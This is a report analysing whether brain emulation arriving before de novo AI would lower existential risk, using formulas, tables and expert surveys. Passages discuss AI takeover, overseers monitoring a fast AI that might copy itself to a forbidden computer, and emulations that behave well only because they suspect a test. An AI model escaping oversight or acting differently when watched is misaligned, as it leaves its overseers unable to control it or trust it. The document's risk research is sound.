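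### The value of q where AI comes late

The appropriate q is therefore the risk of a direct AI transition in a world where AI comes late, which could differ substantially from the overall risk. Suppose that AI has a 90% chance of arriving early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance of arriving late, with a 15% risk. The overall risk is then 28.5%, which is what a survey of people with these views would find. But emulation could come first only in the late worlds, so q is 15%. With an emulation risk of 10%, emulations would have to cut the later AI risk by 63% to break even. Using the overall risk as q would wrongly put that figure at 28%.

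Williams's 70% shows the mismatch because it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and without either, AI will almost certainly arrive before emulation. The Harvard question about unimpeded development has the same problem. These may be reasonable answers about the world as it is heading, but using them in the formula would credit emulation-first with avoiding a danger it would have come too late to avoid.

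The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. If q were 2%, emulation-first could be the safer path only if the emulation transition itself carried a risk below 2%, which would be a lot to expect of a technology that lets people copy minds.

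But part of the gap between 2% and 10% might come from the end date. The question covers only the years to 2100, and in a slow world the AI transition is more likely to happen after that. If the transition had a 40% chance of happening by 2100 in the slow world and were certain to in the rapid one, the risk once it happens would be 5% and 10%, a twofold gap instead of a fivefold one. Some of the gap is surely real, because optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is more dangerous, since it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But the slow scenario describes only the years to 2030, and emulation needs a delay of decades.

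AI could come late because it proves hard to build, or because people decide not to build it. The first case is simpler. The delay would give researchers longer to study weaker systems, and it would not suggest that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, so it would be hard to argue against a lower q.

 

A deliberate halt is harder to interpret. Governments that could hold back every developer for decades, including those in rival countries, would need methods of monitoring and enforcement that would also help when they later tried to build AI carefully. Safety researchers would have those decades to work. Such a halt would go far beyond anything done so far. The median LEAP expert gives an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of some AI system by 2030, but blocking one release falls far short of stopping the technology. AI researchers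 also disagree about whether progress should slow down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 34% slower and 29% the current pace, according to Portfolio. A world that managed a long halt would be unusually good at cooperating, so its q should be lower.

However, governments might have halted AI development because AI had turned out to be dangerous. Some LEAP forecasters expected that warning events would lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. If so, AI is more likely to be hard to control in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one.

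In a hypothetical set of 100 worlds, AI is hard to control in 50, where a direct transition has a 60% risk, and manageable in the other 50, where the risk is 10%. The average risk is 35%. If the hard worlds have more frightening accidents, those accidents might lead to a halt in 15 of them, compared with only 5 of the manageable ones. The 20 worlds with a halt would then have an average risk of 47.5% before any safety work during the halt, because three quarters of them are hard ones. That work would have to cut the risk by 26% just to bring it back to 35%.

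The warning is bad news only once, while research can go on accumulating, so thirty years of serious work might well outweigh the warning that prompted it. But computing would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year. If that continued through a twenty-year halt, the same money would buy about 3,300 times as much computing by the end. Governments could not easily prevent this by freezing chip development, because emulation also needs enormous computers. Each year it would become cheaper to break the ban, and whoever did so could advance very quickly, even with no project already under way.

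How the halt ends matters at least as much as why it began. If governments lift it because researchers have largely solved the control problem, q could be very low, though emulations would then have little left to improve. If it collapses because one country cheats or the others lose patience, the first developer will probably be among the least careful and have better hardware than anyone has today, so q could be higher than current survey estimates.

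### One AI transition or several

Bostrom's diagram shows the AI-first path as one transition, but he writes only that there "might be a single wave". There would be a single wave if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or months, leaving no time for a separate crisis in between.

Experts have not generally assumed such a fast jump. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than thirty years. That estimate is consistent with a jump of a few weeks, but also with a generation of living with human-level machines.

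Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean, roughly, a system more capable than large organisations of people: making the same kind of system bigger, finding a new approach to building AI, having many AIs work as a collective, and using AI to speed up AI research. Each might run into bottlenecks, and they leave open how serious those would be. If progress keeps accelerating, they suggest, "a series of transformative societal changes" might be a more accurate description than a single transformative step. This is a possibility, not a forecast, and they also say that current methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade.

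If there are two steps, q has to cover both. Let a be the risk of the step to human-level AI and b the risk of the later step to superintelligence, given that the first went well. Then

q = a + (1 − a) × b

If a is 10% and b is 20%, q is 28%. Counting only the risk from superintelligence would give 20%. With an emulation risk of 10%, using 28% instead of 20% lowers the required reduction from 44% to 29%. Risks combine in the same way over a longer series, so five steps with a 5% risk each give a total risk of 23%.

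The step to human-level AI helps the case for emulation-first only if emulations make that step safer or unnecessary, because de novo AI still has to pass through human level in a world of emulations. Emulations might largely remove it as a separate upheaval. Society would already have adjusted to digital workers who can be copied at will, so human-level AI would bring fewer surprises, and the remaining dangerous step would be the one to superintelligence. Both orders would then have two waves. If the emulation transition were exactly as risky as the step to human-level AI that it replaced, the two orders would be equally risky even if the step to superintelligence became no safer. In the example, losing the first step alone cuts the later AI risk from 28% to 20%, which is the 29% reduction. However, emulations would not remove the risk that comes from inhuman motives, and a human-level AI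 without human motives might be dangerous even to people accustomed to digital minds.

A gap between the two AI steps also gives AI-first some of the advantage people hope to get from emulations. If the first step goes well, human-level AI can work on the control problem quickly and in large numbers before anyone builds a superintelligence. b should already include that help, so emulations would improve on it only to the extent that they were more trustworthy than the AI workers or did better research.

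Estimates with short horizons are the most likely to leave out a later step. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade, which might include the arrival of human-level AI but not what comes after it. The AI Impacts question has no end date, so it covers the whole sequence. Its mean of 18% is a sensible starting point, provided it is then adjusted for a world where AI comes late.

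## The risk of the emulation transition and the years after it

Surveys give at least a starting point for q. It is harder to estimate p1, the chance that the emulation transition itself ends in existential catastrophe, because writers on emulation have mostly argued about its dangers without putting numbers on them. An estimate depends on how the transition could go wrong, how likely each failure is and whether the damage would be permanent. Emulation-first also has two drawbacks that p1 doesn't include. Danger builds up in the years before AI arrives, and humanity might survive with a somewhat less valuable future than it could have had.

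### Three supposed advantages

The hope that p1 is low rests on three supposed advantages of emulations over de novo AI, which Bostrom describes and questions in *Superintelligence* (pp. 242–243).

One reason the emulation transition might be less risky than an AI transition is that people would understand what emulations can do. Everyone has lifelong experience of human minds, including their strengths and typical mistakes, but nobody has comparable experience of a human-level AI. Salamon concludes that because emulations would be more or less human, governments and companies could prepare more of the safety arrangements before the technology existed.

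Bostrom finds it plausible that people would understand what an unaltered emulation can do, but knowing this is different from knowing how it would respond to attempts to improve it. Careful programmers might design an AI to be understandable in both respects, so he thinks it unclear whether emulations would be more predictable than such an AI. His objection is weaker when emulations are compared with today's AI, because companies train it on huge amounts of data and do not design its reasoning step by step. Even so, familiarity with human minds is most useful while emulations remain unaltered, and their owners would have strong reasons to alter them.

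Emulations might also inherit human motives. Bostrom replies that capturing someone's values may require a very accurate copy, and that even a perfect copy might not be safe, since people can be selfish and cruel. Engineers would presumably choose to scan people of exceptional character, but nobody knows how a good person would behave after waking up as software, becoming far more intelligent than anyone alive and getting a chance to rule the world. He grants that an emulation would be much less likely than an AI built from scratch to care about something utterly alien, such as the number of paperclips. He says whether that is reassuring depends on the reader's view of human nature.

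In note 22 he asks how much value would be lost if one random person's desires shaped the future instead of everyone's. He says the answer might depend heavily on the standard of value and on whether one counts the person's actual desires or the ones they would have after ideal reflection. So two people who agree on the chance that an emulation will seize power could still disagree widely about p1 if one thinks the resulting future would be mediocre and the other thinks it would be almost worthless.

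The remaining advantage is a slower takeoff, or a more gradual rise from human-level to far superhuman ability. Emulations would use computers less efficiently than a well-designed AI, so they would have less spare computing power to expand into. An AI might also use all the available hardware for one enormous mind, while emulations would surpass biological people only in speed and numbers. A slower takeoff would give people more time to correct mistakes. However, Bostrom points out that it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers coexist and none is in charge, and he doubts this would be desirable.

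Katja Grace doubts that the takeoff would be slower at all. In *Superintelligence 27* she notes an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, presumably the point she had made earlier in the reading group, that engineers would be copying a finished design. The speed probably depends on which part of the technology is ready last. If the last obstacle is the cost of computing, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and the world will have years to get used to them. If it is scanning or the modelling of cells, plenty of cheap hardware may already be available, and the first success could be followed by a million emulated workers within days.

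Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a problem for the emulation-first strategy, because computing could become thousands of times cheaper during a halt to AI long enough to put emulation first. Emulation could then arrive more abruptly, unless emulating a human brain takes so much computation that hardware is still the obstacle.

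### Damaged and altered copies

A distorted copy that could do a person's job but lacked the person's scruples would be hard to recognise. Engineers would quickly find out whether a copied accountant can do accounts, but it would be much harder to tell whether she still objects to cheating, and a copy whose intelligence was intact could hide the change. The result would be catastrophic if such copies spread widely, or took charge of something important, before anyone noticed.

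Testers would have some tools that employers of humans lack. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers examine the running software. Salamon points out that testers could restart a copy and test it again, so that it would meet every temptation with no memory of how it had behaved before. She adds that moral objections might prevent this, and a project that feared a close rival might not bother. The risk from poor copies therefore depends on how much time the leading project has and how good the scans are.

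Deliberate alteration is harder to guard against. Shulman describes how owners could run thousands or millions of copies of one person through different kinds of training, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or different genes. He expects most of these changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few to make them more productive, and owners to build on those.

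This process selects for performance, and any change in motives that comes with a performance gain gets copied too. As an illustration, if each round had a 1% chance of corrupting the copies' values in a way that the testers miss, the chance of this happening at least once in fifty rounds would be 39%. Fast emulations might get through fifty rounds in a few months.

The drift in the copies' values might correct itself. Copies that became clever enough could work out how to improve themselves further without changing what they cared about, and long pauses between rounds of improvement would give them time to do so. Owners could also stop after a modest gain in intelligence. But everyone with the technology would have to show the same restraint, since one careless project could cause a disaster.

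The people who agreed to be copied might not be the most careful. Early scans would destroy the brain and might fail, so living volunteers would tend to be unusually willing to take risks. Experimenting on oneself by making many broken copies would also put off most cautious people. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died would reduce this bias, but only if those people had been more careful than the volunteers.

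### One group of copies in control

If a single person can be copied without limit, whoever owns the most computers can have a huge workforce with the same opinions. In note 26, Bostrom says that if scanning is the bottleneck, the early emulation population might consist of vast numbers of copies of very few people. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively suggest it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the first population of emulations would then be larger. One clan of copies would find it harder to dominate a large population drawn from many people.

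Shulman examines what might happen if related emulations, such as copies of the same person, were ready to sacrifice themselves for their group's shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. He thinks it might multiply its output severalfold by saving a worker in peak condition, making a copy for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. An emulation that cared about its own survival would rather escape than work on those terms.

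Some people alive today might accept dying so that a copy of them can carry on. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. This evidence is limited, because the question was about one future copy, not about dying so that a sibling copy can carry on. He also gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life's projects.

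The attitude could also spread from one generation to the next. An emulation that cared only about its own future copies, and about all of them equally, would do best if those copies cared about each other, so it would have a reason to train them to be more selfless than it was.

Competition would then favour the groups that did this. In Shulman's account, owners keep making copies until an emulation's wage only just covers the hardware it runs on. At that point, even a slightly more productive group can outbid the others for computers, and workers who insist on their own survival can no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware. A government could outlaw the practice, but countries that allowed it might grow much faster, with economies that could double every few weeks. Other countries would then have to choose between abandoning their laws and falling behind.

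Bostrom argues that a legal ban on deleting emulations against their will would make superorganisms more competitive, because ordinary employers would have to keep paying for obsolete workers indefinitely, whereas members of a superorganism would delete themselves when they were no longer useful. One weakness he identifies is that a group copied from one person has a narrower range of talents than its rivals, although it could train different copies as accountants, engineers and so on.

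A superorganism could make a catastrophe permanent. Shulman imagines a state that staffs its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one loyal official, perhaps one for each of the other residents, and replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. Unlike past tyrannies, such a state would not depend on officials who could change their minds or rulers who grew old. The same officials could equally well enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons. Shulman concludes that superorganisms increase the danger of a single power with bad values and reduce the danger of unrestrained competition. He suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations for benevolent character.

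Not all of this danger is specific to emulation. Bostrom observes that the members of a superorganism need a common goal but need not be copies of one person. Copies of a de novo AI might share a goal just as well. Anyone who adds several points to p1 because of this danger should therefore check whether their q already includes a similar takeover by AI.

### Theft and war between rivals

A thief who breaks into a computer today might steal money or secrets. With emulations, the thief could run workers or soldiers on the machine. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore link the risk of emulation to computer security, particularly to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time. If processor time is easy to steal, military and economic power could shift very quickly, so emulation is more likely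 to destabilise relations between countries.

Their advice on secrecy also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. Publishing the technology would make it safer if they can, and might make it more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively favour openness because of some arguments that secure computers are possible. The AI systems that recently found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux could help defenders or attackers, depending on whether the patches are installed before the flaws are exploited.

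Emulations could also weaken the fear of retaliation. Shulman compares two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population in return. Each individual would face a 90% chance of death, but the superorganisms could replace their lost members once they had built new hardware, and would regard the losses as no worse than the deletions they carry out every day. Bostrom extends this argument to digital minds in general, because anyone with a safe backup can expect to be revived.

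Retaliation might still deter an attacker if it could destroy every backup, or so much industry that nobody could build new computers for a long time. Such a war might not end civilisation, since one side could win and rebuild. The survivors would then face the danger of rule by a single power that had won because it was willing to attack first. Biological people would have no backups, so a war that the emulations regarded as a temporary setback could kill most of the human population.

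However, copying might make treaties easier to enforce. Two rival states may refuse to ban a weapon, even if the ban would benefit both, because neither can check that the other is complying. Shulman proposes inspection teams of copies from each side, running inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and the states would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state so that, unlike human inspectors, they could not take military secrets home. If the scheme worked, it could make war less likely than it is now, but it would fail if one side could hack the inspectors, so it too depends on secure computers.

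### Values lost through competition

Even if there were no war and nobody took over, competition might slowly remove much of what makes life worth living. Bostrom says there is no guarantee that music, humour, friendship, sport, philosophy or other things people value would help a digital mind survive. The most successful minds might do nothing but dull, intense work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output, and they might not be conscious. Salamon makes the related point that engineers could separate the skills needed for a job from the other human qualities that have always come with them.

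Evolution has always been competitive and has still produced creatures that joke and sing, but Bostrom argues that these habits probably had uses that digital minds would no longer need. Play lets young animals practise adult skills, but an emulation could start life as an adult. Showing off can attract mates, which software doesn't need because it reproduces by copying. Extravagant displays also prove qualities that are hard to fake, but an emulation might prove them with fewer resources by letting an auditor test it in simulations or inspect its code. Bostrom accepts that some valuable traits might survive, but he doesn't think we can count on it.

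Shulman explains why individuals could not simply refuse to take part. If a software change increases productivity but risks insanity or altered values, a group that rejects it may earn too little to pay for its hardware. He also warns that space colonists who put nearly everything they had into travelling faster might reach new resources before everyone else, leaving little for worthwhile lives. It would be too late to stop this once colonists had dispersed too widely to coordinate.

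The people affected would see at least some of it coming. Shulman thinks it plausible that emulations would try to form a single authority to prevent it, though by then evolutionary pressure might have made their values rather inhuman. Much depends on how quickly they act. If AI arrived soon after emulation and went well, it could halt the competition before much was lost. But a superintelligence that faithfully served a population with impoverished values would make the loss permanent.

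### Putting a number on p1

Competition does its worst damage when nobody is in charge, and a lasting tyranny requires somebody to be in charge. A world cannot have both at once, so it would be wrong to estimate their chances separately and then add them up. It is better to split the calculation according to whether one group gains control:

p1 = d + (1 − d) × [s × x + (1 − s) × y]

Here d is the chance that damaged or altered copies cause a catastrophe before the world settles into a lasting arrangement. If they don't, s is the chance that one group gains control, x is the chance that its rule is a catastrophe, and y is the chance of an early catastrophe, such as a war, if power stays divided. If d is 5%, s is 40%, x is 10% and y is 2%, then p1 is 9.9%, close to the 10% in the earlier examples. The table changes one of these illustrative values at a time.

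| Change | p1 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| Better testing halves d, to 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Better choice of people to copy halves x, to 5% | 8.0% |
| Superorganisms double s, to 80% | 13.0% |

Doubling the chance of a takeover raises p1 by only about three points, because it also reduces the risk from a divided world. It would lower p1 if x were smaller than y, meaning that a single ruler was less dangerous than rivalry. So whether superorganisms raise or lower the risk depends on which of x and y is larger.

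The figures should also fit a world in which AI comes late. If governments had halted AI development and could monitor every large computer for banned AI, they could also watch for illegal copies and reckless experiments, which would reduce d. But a secret project would have cheap hardware and little competition, so it could gain a long lead, which would raise s.

### The years before AI arrives

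In the formula for two transitions, the world goes straight from emulation to AI. In practice there might be years between them, with a continuing risk of war, tyranny or some other disaster. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is h in each year and the gap lasts T years, the chance of getting through the gap is exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of surviving everything is then

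(1 − p1) × exp(−hT) × (1 − p2)

Suppose that q is 20%, p1 is 10% and emulations bring the later AI risk, p2, down to 11%. Without a gap between the transitions, emulation-first has a total risk of 19.9%, slightly below the 20% risk of going straight to AI. If there is a gap of 25 years with a yearly hazard of 0.2%, the chance of getting through it is 95.1%, and the total risk rises to 23.8%, so emulation-first becomes the riskier path. Because the original margin was so small, a gap of just eight months would be enough to make it riskier.

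A bigger improvement in AI safety allows a longer gap. If p2 were 5%, emulation-first would have a total risk of 14.5% without a gap, and at the same hazard it would keep its advantage for a gap of up to about 33 years. In general, emulation-first has the lower total risk as long as hT < ln[(1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (1 − q)].

The full hazard counts against emulation-first only if going straight to AI would have ended the danger at the start of those 25 years. If AI would have arrived on the same date in either order, the world without emulations would have faced its own yearly hazard in the meantime, so only the difference between the two hazards matters. If the hazard were, for illustration, 0.2% a year with emulations and 0.1% without, emulation-first in the example with p2 at 11% would be equivalent to a risk of 21.9%, still worse than 20%.

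The yearly hazard may not be constant either. A society of emulations might be most unstable at the beginning, before it had laws and habits suited to people who can copy themselves. The sum of the yearly hazards then replaces hT. Three years at 1% followed by 22 years at 0.1% gives 5.2%, close to the 5% from 25 years at 0.2%. A society that became safer over time would have a reason to postpone AI after the more dangerous early years.

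In note 31, Bostrom considers how long to delay superintelligence when the world faces a background risk every year. If one doesn't discount future benefits, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the AI risk by more than that year's background risk. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, emulations would need to reduce the AI risk by about 0.2 percentage points each year to justify waiting.

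It is less clear whether to count calendar years or the years that emulations experience. Emulations on fast computers might experience a century in one calendar year. An asteroid impact would be no more likely in that time, so natural hazards depend on calendar years. But war, coups and reckless inventions result from decisions, and emulations would make far more decisions in a calendar year than we do. If they ran 100 times as fast as biological people and the 0.2% hazard applied to each year they experienced, a gap of 25 calendar years would contain 2,500 years of risk, and the chance of surviving it would be under 1%.

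But emulations working 100 times as fast might also develop AI 100 times as fast. A gap that would have lasted 25 years would then last three months, with the same 5% risk as before. Bostrom makes this point with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would change the scale on which we measure time, but the outcome would be the same unless some processes sped up more than others.

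Factories, power stations and biological governments would not speed up much, so a crisis among emulations could be over before any human cabinet had met. If emulations held back AI for decades of calendar time to study how to control it, they would experience thousands of years, in which they could quarrel as well as think. Proponents of emulation-first who count the extra thinking time should also count the political risk over those same subjective years, unless they expect one authority or a reliable treaty to keep the peace.

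A single authority would shift risk from the gap to the transition. In the table above, doubling the chance of a takeover raised p1 from 9.9% to 13.0%. Suppose the yearly hazard over a 25-year gap is 0.2% without this change but averages only 0.05% with it, because a ruling power usually prevents wars. The combined risk of the emulation transition and the gap is then 14.3% without the change and 14.1% with it. On these illustrative numbers, superorganisms make almost no difference to the combined risk, though they would seem clearly harmful if we considered only p1.

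### Outcomes between success and catastrophe

So far, this report has assumed that every world either suffers an existential catastrophe or keeps its whole future. One argument is that emulation is especially likely to lead to something in between. On a common view of de novo superintelligence, the future is about as good as it can be if its makers give it the right goals, and everyone dies if they fail. Emulations start with human values, and people who enhance them would be trying not to damage those values too much. If they partly succeeded, the future could be much worse than the best one but much better than extinction.

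On this argument, p1 overstates the danger of emulation in some ways and understates it in others. An emulation regime that wasted 60% of the future's value would count as an existential catastrophe, because most of that value would be permanently lost, yet it would be far better than extinction. A regime that wasted 20% would not count as a catastrophe, so under p1 it would be equivalent to a complete success. Because human minds are capable of cruelty, emulation may also be somewhat more likely than AI to produce an outcome worse than extinction, which would call for the extra weight described earlier.

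The contrast with AI is probably too sharp, because today's AI systems learn largely from human writing and might also end up with a partial or distorted version of human values. But there is more reason to expect intermediate outcomes from an emulation, since it starts with a whole human character, while an AI trained on text may learn little more than how people talk.

To include partial losses, let v be the average share of attainable value that a world keeps if it goes through the emulation era and both transitions without a catastrophe. If a successful direct transition to AI keeps everything, emulation-first is the better order when

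(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × v > 1 − q

With q at 20%, p1 at 10% and p2 at 5%, the chance of getting through both transitions is 85.5%, compared with 80% for AI-first. Emulation-first is better only if v is at least about 94%. It would lose its advantage if the emulation era reduced the value of every surviving world by a little over 6%, or the value of about a third of them by a fifth. A clan of copies that kept a modest but permanent share of power for itself might do that much damage without causing anything we would call a disaster.

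How much value could be lost in the emulation era without changing the conclusion depends heavily on q. In this example, emulations cut the AI risk by 75%. If they did the same for a q of 50%, v would need to be only about 63%, and for a q of 80%, about 28%. A loss that pushed v below 28% would already count as an existential catastrophe, so partial losses can't change the conclusion for someone who puts q at 80%. They matter a great deal for someone who puts it at 20%.

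The gap between the transitions reduces the allowance further. In the example with q at 20% and p2 at 5%, a yearly hazard of 0.2% for 25 years would raise the required share from 94% to about 98%. But a successful AI-first world might also lose value, for instance if its superintelligence served the interests of one company or country. If such worlds kept 90% of the attainable value on average, emulation-first would need to keep only about 84% ignoring the hazard during the gap, or 89% including it.

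## How much safer the later AI transition could be

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk and the emulation transition a 10% risk. Emulation-first is then safer only if p2, the risk of the later AI transition, is below 11.1%, so emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by about 44%. Neither Bostrom nor Salamon estimates this reduction, r, but both describe several ways emulations might lower the risk.

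Developers might launch a dangerous AI carelessly, knowing that nobody had solved the control problem or skipping precautions because a rival was close behind. Careful developers might also launch one by mistake, wrongly believing it was safe. Emulations could prevent careless launches by ending the competition between developers, and mistaken launches by doing better safety research.

Suppose that emulations would prevent 75% of careless launches but only 25% of mistaken ones. If careless launches make up three quarters of the 20% risk, p2 is 7.5%, well below the limit. If they make up only a quarter, p2 is 12.5% and emulation-first is the riskier order. These proportions are invented, but they show that r depends on what one thinks is most likely to go wrong with AI and on how capable the emulations are.

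Early enthusiasts for emulation had few doubts that r was positive. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. The poll is weak evidence because participants had chosen to attend such a workshop. It also concerned only the AI transition, not the total risk of developing emulations first.

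### Overseers who could keep up with an AI

An AI that worked 1,000 times as fast as a person could do nearly 17 hours of human work in a minute, so its human supervisors would learn what it had done only afterwards. Emulations on fast computers could follow it in real time, and a project could run enough copies to check everything it did. Salamon lists this as one of three ways emulations could make AI safer. Bostrom adds that AI's arrival would be less explosive in a world that already had digital minds, because the AI would have less of an advantage over everyone else. But he calls this consideration "not too weighty", since a mature AI could still be far ahead of any emulation.

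Running emulated overseers faster, or running more of them, does not make them understand more. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, that the case for trusting a superintelligence might rest on concepts humans cannot follow. An emulated reviewer could read such an argument a thousand times in an afternoon and still not know whether it was sound. Fast overseers would help most against an AI whose individual actions are recognisably bad, such as copying itself to a forbidden computer.

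Emulations could also be cleverer than the people who oversee AI today. Even without altering anyone, a project could copy the best available researcher as many times as its computers allowed. Bostrom thinks this would have the same advantages as raising human intelligence biologically, which he discusses on pages 233 to 236.

Cleverer people would not necessarily make the AI transition safer, because they would also build AI sooner. If they only did all research faster, they would know no more about safety at launch than less clever people would. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect a gain in safety. Progress on the control problem may depend more on exceptional ability than progress on AI does, since AI researchers also learn by trial and error, which takes time however clever they are. Cleverer people are also more likely to recognise that the control problem needs solving. In addition,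 the people in charge at launch would be better at applying the available solutions and improvising whatever was missing.

The argument that emulations would help people recognise the problem is probably somewhat weaker now than in 2014. A world that had delayed AI for decades because of its dangers would have little need for emulations to notice them. Most of the value of clever overseers depends on the still-disputed claim that safety research relies unusually heavily on brilliance.

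Salamon's remaining suggestions concern how well people know human minds and how cheaply emulations could think. Psychologists could work out in advance whom to copy, and economists could plan the institutions in which the copies would work, using mechanism design, the study of rules that make it in people's interest to behave as intended. In her talk, Salamon compares the result to the panopticon, a prison laid out so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time. A project could test people repeatedly and then place them in narrow roles, which would make the team as a whole more predictable than any of its members.

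The AI transition would benefit from emulated staff who did not leak designs, hide bad results or launch early under pressure. Testers could put them in completely convincing staged situations, since an emulation's surroundings are software too. But an emulation that knew this would have reason to suspect a test whenever someone offered it power, and might behave well for that reason alone.

Salamon mentions other possible advantages too. Emulations might live indefinitely and so care more about the distant future, and having lived through one radical technological change, they might take the next one more seriously. These advantages are hard to count on, though, because people who feel threatened by their own obsolescence do not always become more prudent.

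### What a lead is worth

One argument for emulation-first is that a leading project could gain time to work on safety. In her talk, Salamon imagines an arms race in which one side gets to emulation months or years before the other. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leader's emulations ran 1,000 times as fast as people, a lead of that length would give them 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Bostrom assumes a six-month lead and emulations running at 100,000 times human speed, which would give them 50,000 subjective years to work on the control problem before any rival emulations existed.

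He assumes that these emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety, and that nobody disturbs them. They could also make many copies of themselves to work on different parts of the problem. If the front-runner used its lead to become a singleton, it could take as long as it liked.

Running one emulation at 100,000 times human speed would take roughly as much computing as running 100,000 emulations at normal speed. Over six months, the leader could use that computing for either one emulation that thinks for 50,000 subjective years or 100,000 emulations that each work for six months. Doing both would take twice as many computers, and the leader would also need some of its computers for AI experiments.

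Experiments are the bigger difficulty, because they take as long as they take. A training run lasts just as many hours when the researcher waiting for it thinks quickly, and so does the construction of a chip factory. Let e be the share of an ordinary research project that goes on such waiting, L the length of the lead in years and S the speed of the emulations relative to people. The lead is then worth

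L / [e + (1 − e) / S]

years of research at ordinary human speed. Neither Bostrom nor Salamon makes this adjustment, which follows a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The table applies it to their two examples, with illustrative values of e.

| Share of research spent waiting (e) | Six months at 100,000 times human speed | Four years at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 years | 4,000 years |
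| 0.1% | 495 years | 2,000 years |
| 1% | 50 years | 364 years |
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 8 years |

If researchers spend even one hour in a thousand waiting for experiments, Bostrom's 50,000 years shrink to about 500, and Salamon's example becomes the better one. If they wait 10% of the time, Bostrom's front-runner gains five years of ordinary research, which is still useful. The calendar length of the lead then matters far more than the speed of the emulations. Emulations could shorten the waiting by running many experiments at once, if they had enough computers, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

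The same speed would help emulations build AI. A front-runner with no rivals could choose to work only on safety, so the acceleration would do little harm while the lead lasted. Once a rival had emulations, the front-runner would have much less time than it had planned for. If a rival needed ten years of ordinary work to build AI, and a tenth of that was waiting that emulations couldn't speed up, emulations running at 100,000 times human speed could do it in about a year.

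Salamon's remaining mechanism might lead emulations to build AI more carefully. Today computing gets cheaper quickly, and developers can often improve an AI by using more of it without understanding the system any better. If emulations sped up along with their computers, the computers would not seem to them to get any faster. Salamon expects emulations to have much more thinking time per unit of computing, and so to rely more on theory and less on brute force.

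In the talk, she illustrates the idea with a joke by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The drop would stop for emulations that sped up with the hardware, but not for anyone else, and a reckless project could buy the same computers and use them for brute force. The mechanism therefore works best if the careful emulations are the only ones building AI.

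### How a front-runner could lose its lead

In note 25, Bostrom concedes that the front-runner may not have such a large lead and may not be able to form a singleton. The nuclear example gives some grounds for worry. Spies inside the American project contributed a good deal to the Soviet bomb of 1949, so theft can shorten a lead. During its four-year monopoly, the American government also tried and failed to get an agreement on international control of atomic energy, so a front-runner may not manage to use the lead it has.

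A lead in emulation could be easier to steal than a bomb design, because emulations are files. A thief who copied the leader's emulated researchers and enough of its notes would have the leader's staff as well as its technology. The leader could reduce this danger by keeping everything in one guarded building, but it would then have fewer computers and less outside scrutiny.

Bostrom adds in the same note that a singleton might arise before AI even without emulations. The world could then take as long as it needed in either order, so a longer lead would no longer be a reason to prefer emulation first. This possibility deserves more weight here than Bostrom gives it, because if emulation came first as a result of governments jointly halting AI, those governments would already have much of what the front-runner's lead is supposed to provide, and emulations would have less left to improve.

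### Foresight or experiment

How much of safety research consists of waiting depends on the kind of problem. Bostrom compares two kinds on page 235. He imagines a future weapon that gives every war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. To survive it, humanity would have to learn to avoid war, perhaps through generations of gentler habits or the shock of smaller conflicts. Cleverer people would still need time to learn this, and might not do so much faster.

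He thinks the control problem is different because it calls for foresight, reasoning and theoretical insight. Nobody can practise on an intelligence explosion, because once one happens it is too late to learn from it. He therefore expects trial and error to play a limited role, and doubts that the number of years before the explosion matters much in itself. He thinks the important things are how much intellectual progress people have made by then and how skilled they are when it happens. If he is right, e is tiny and the upper rows of the table apply.

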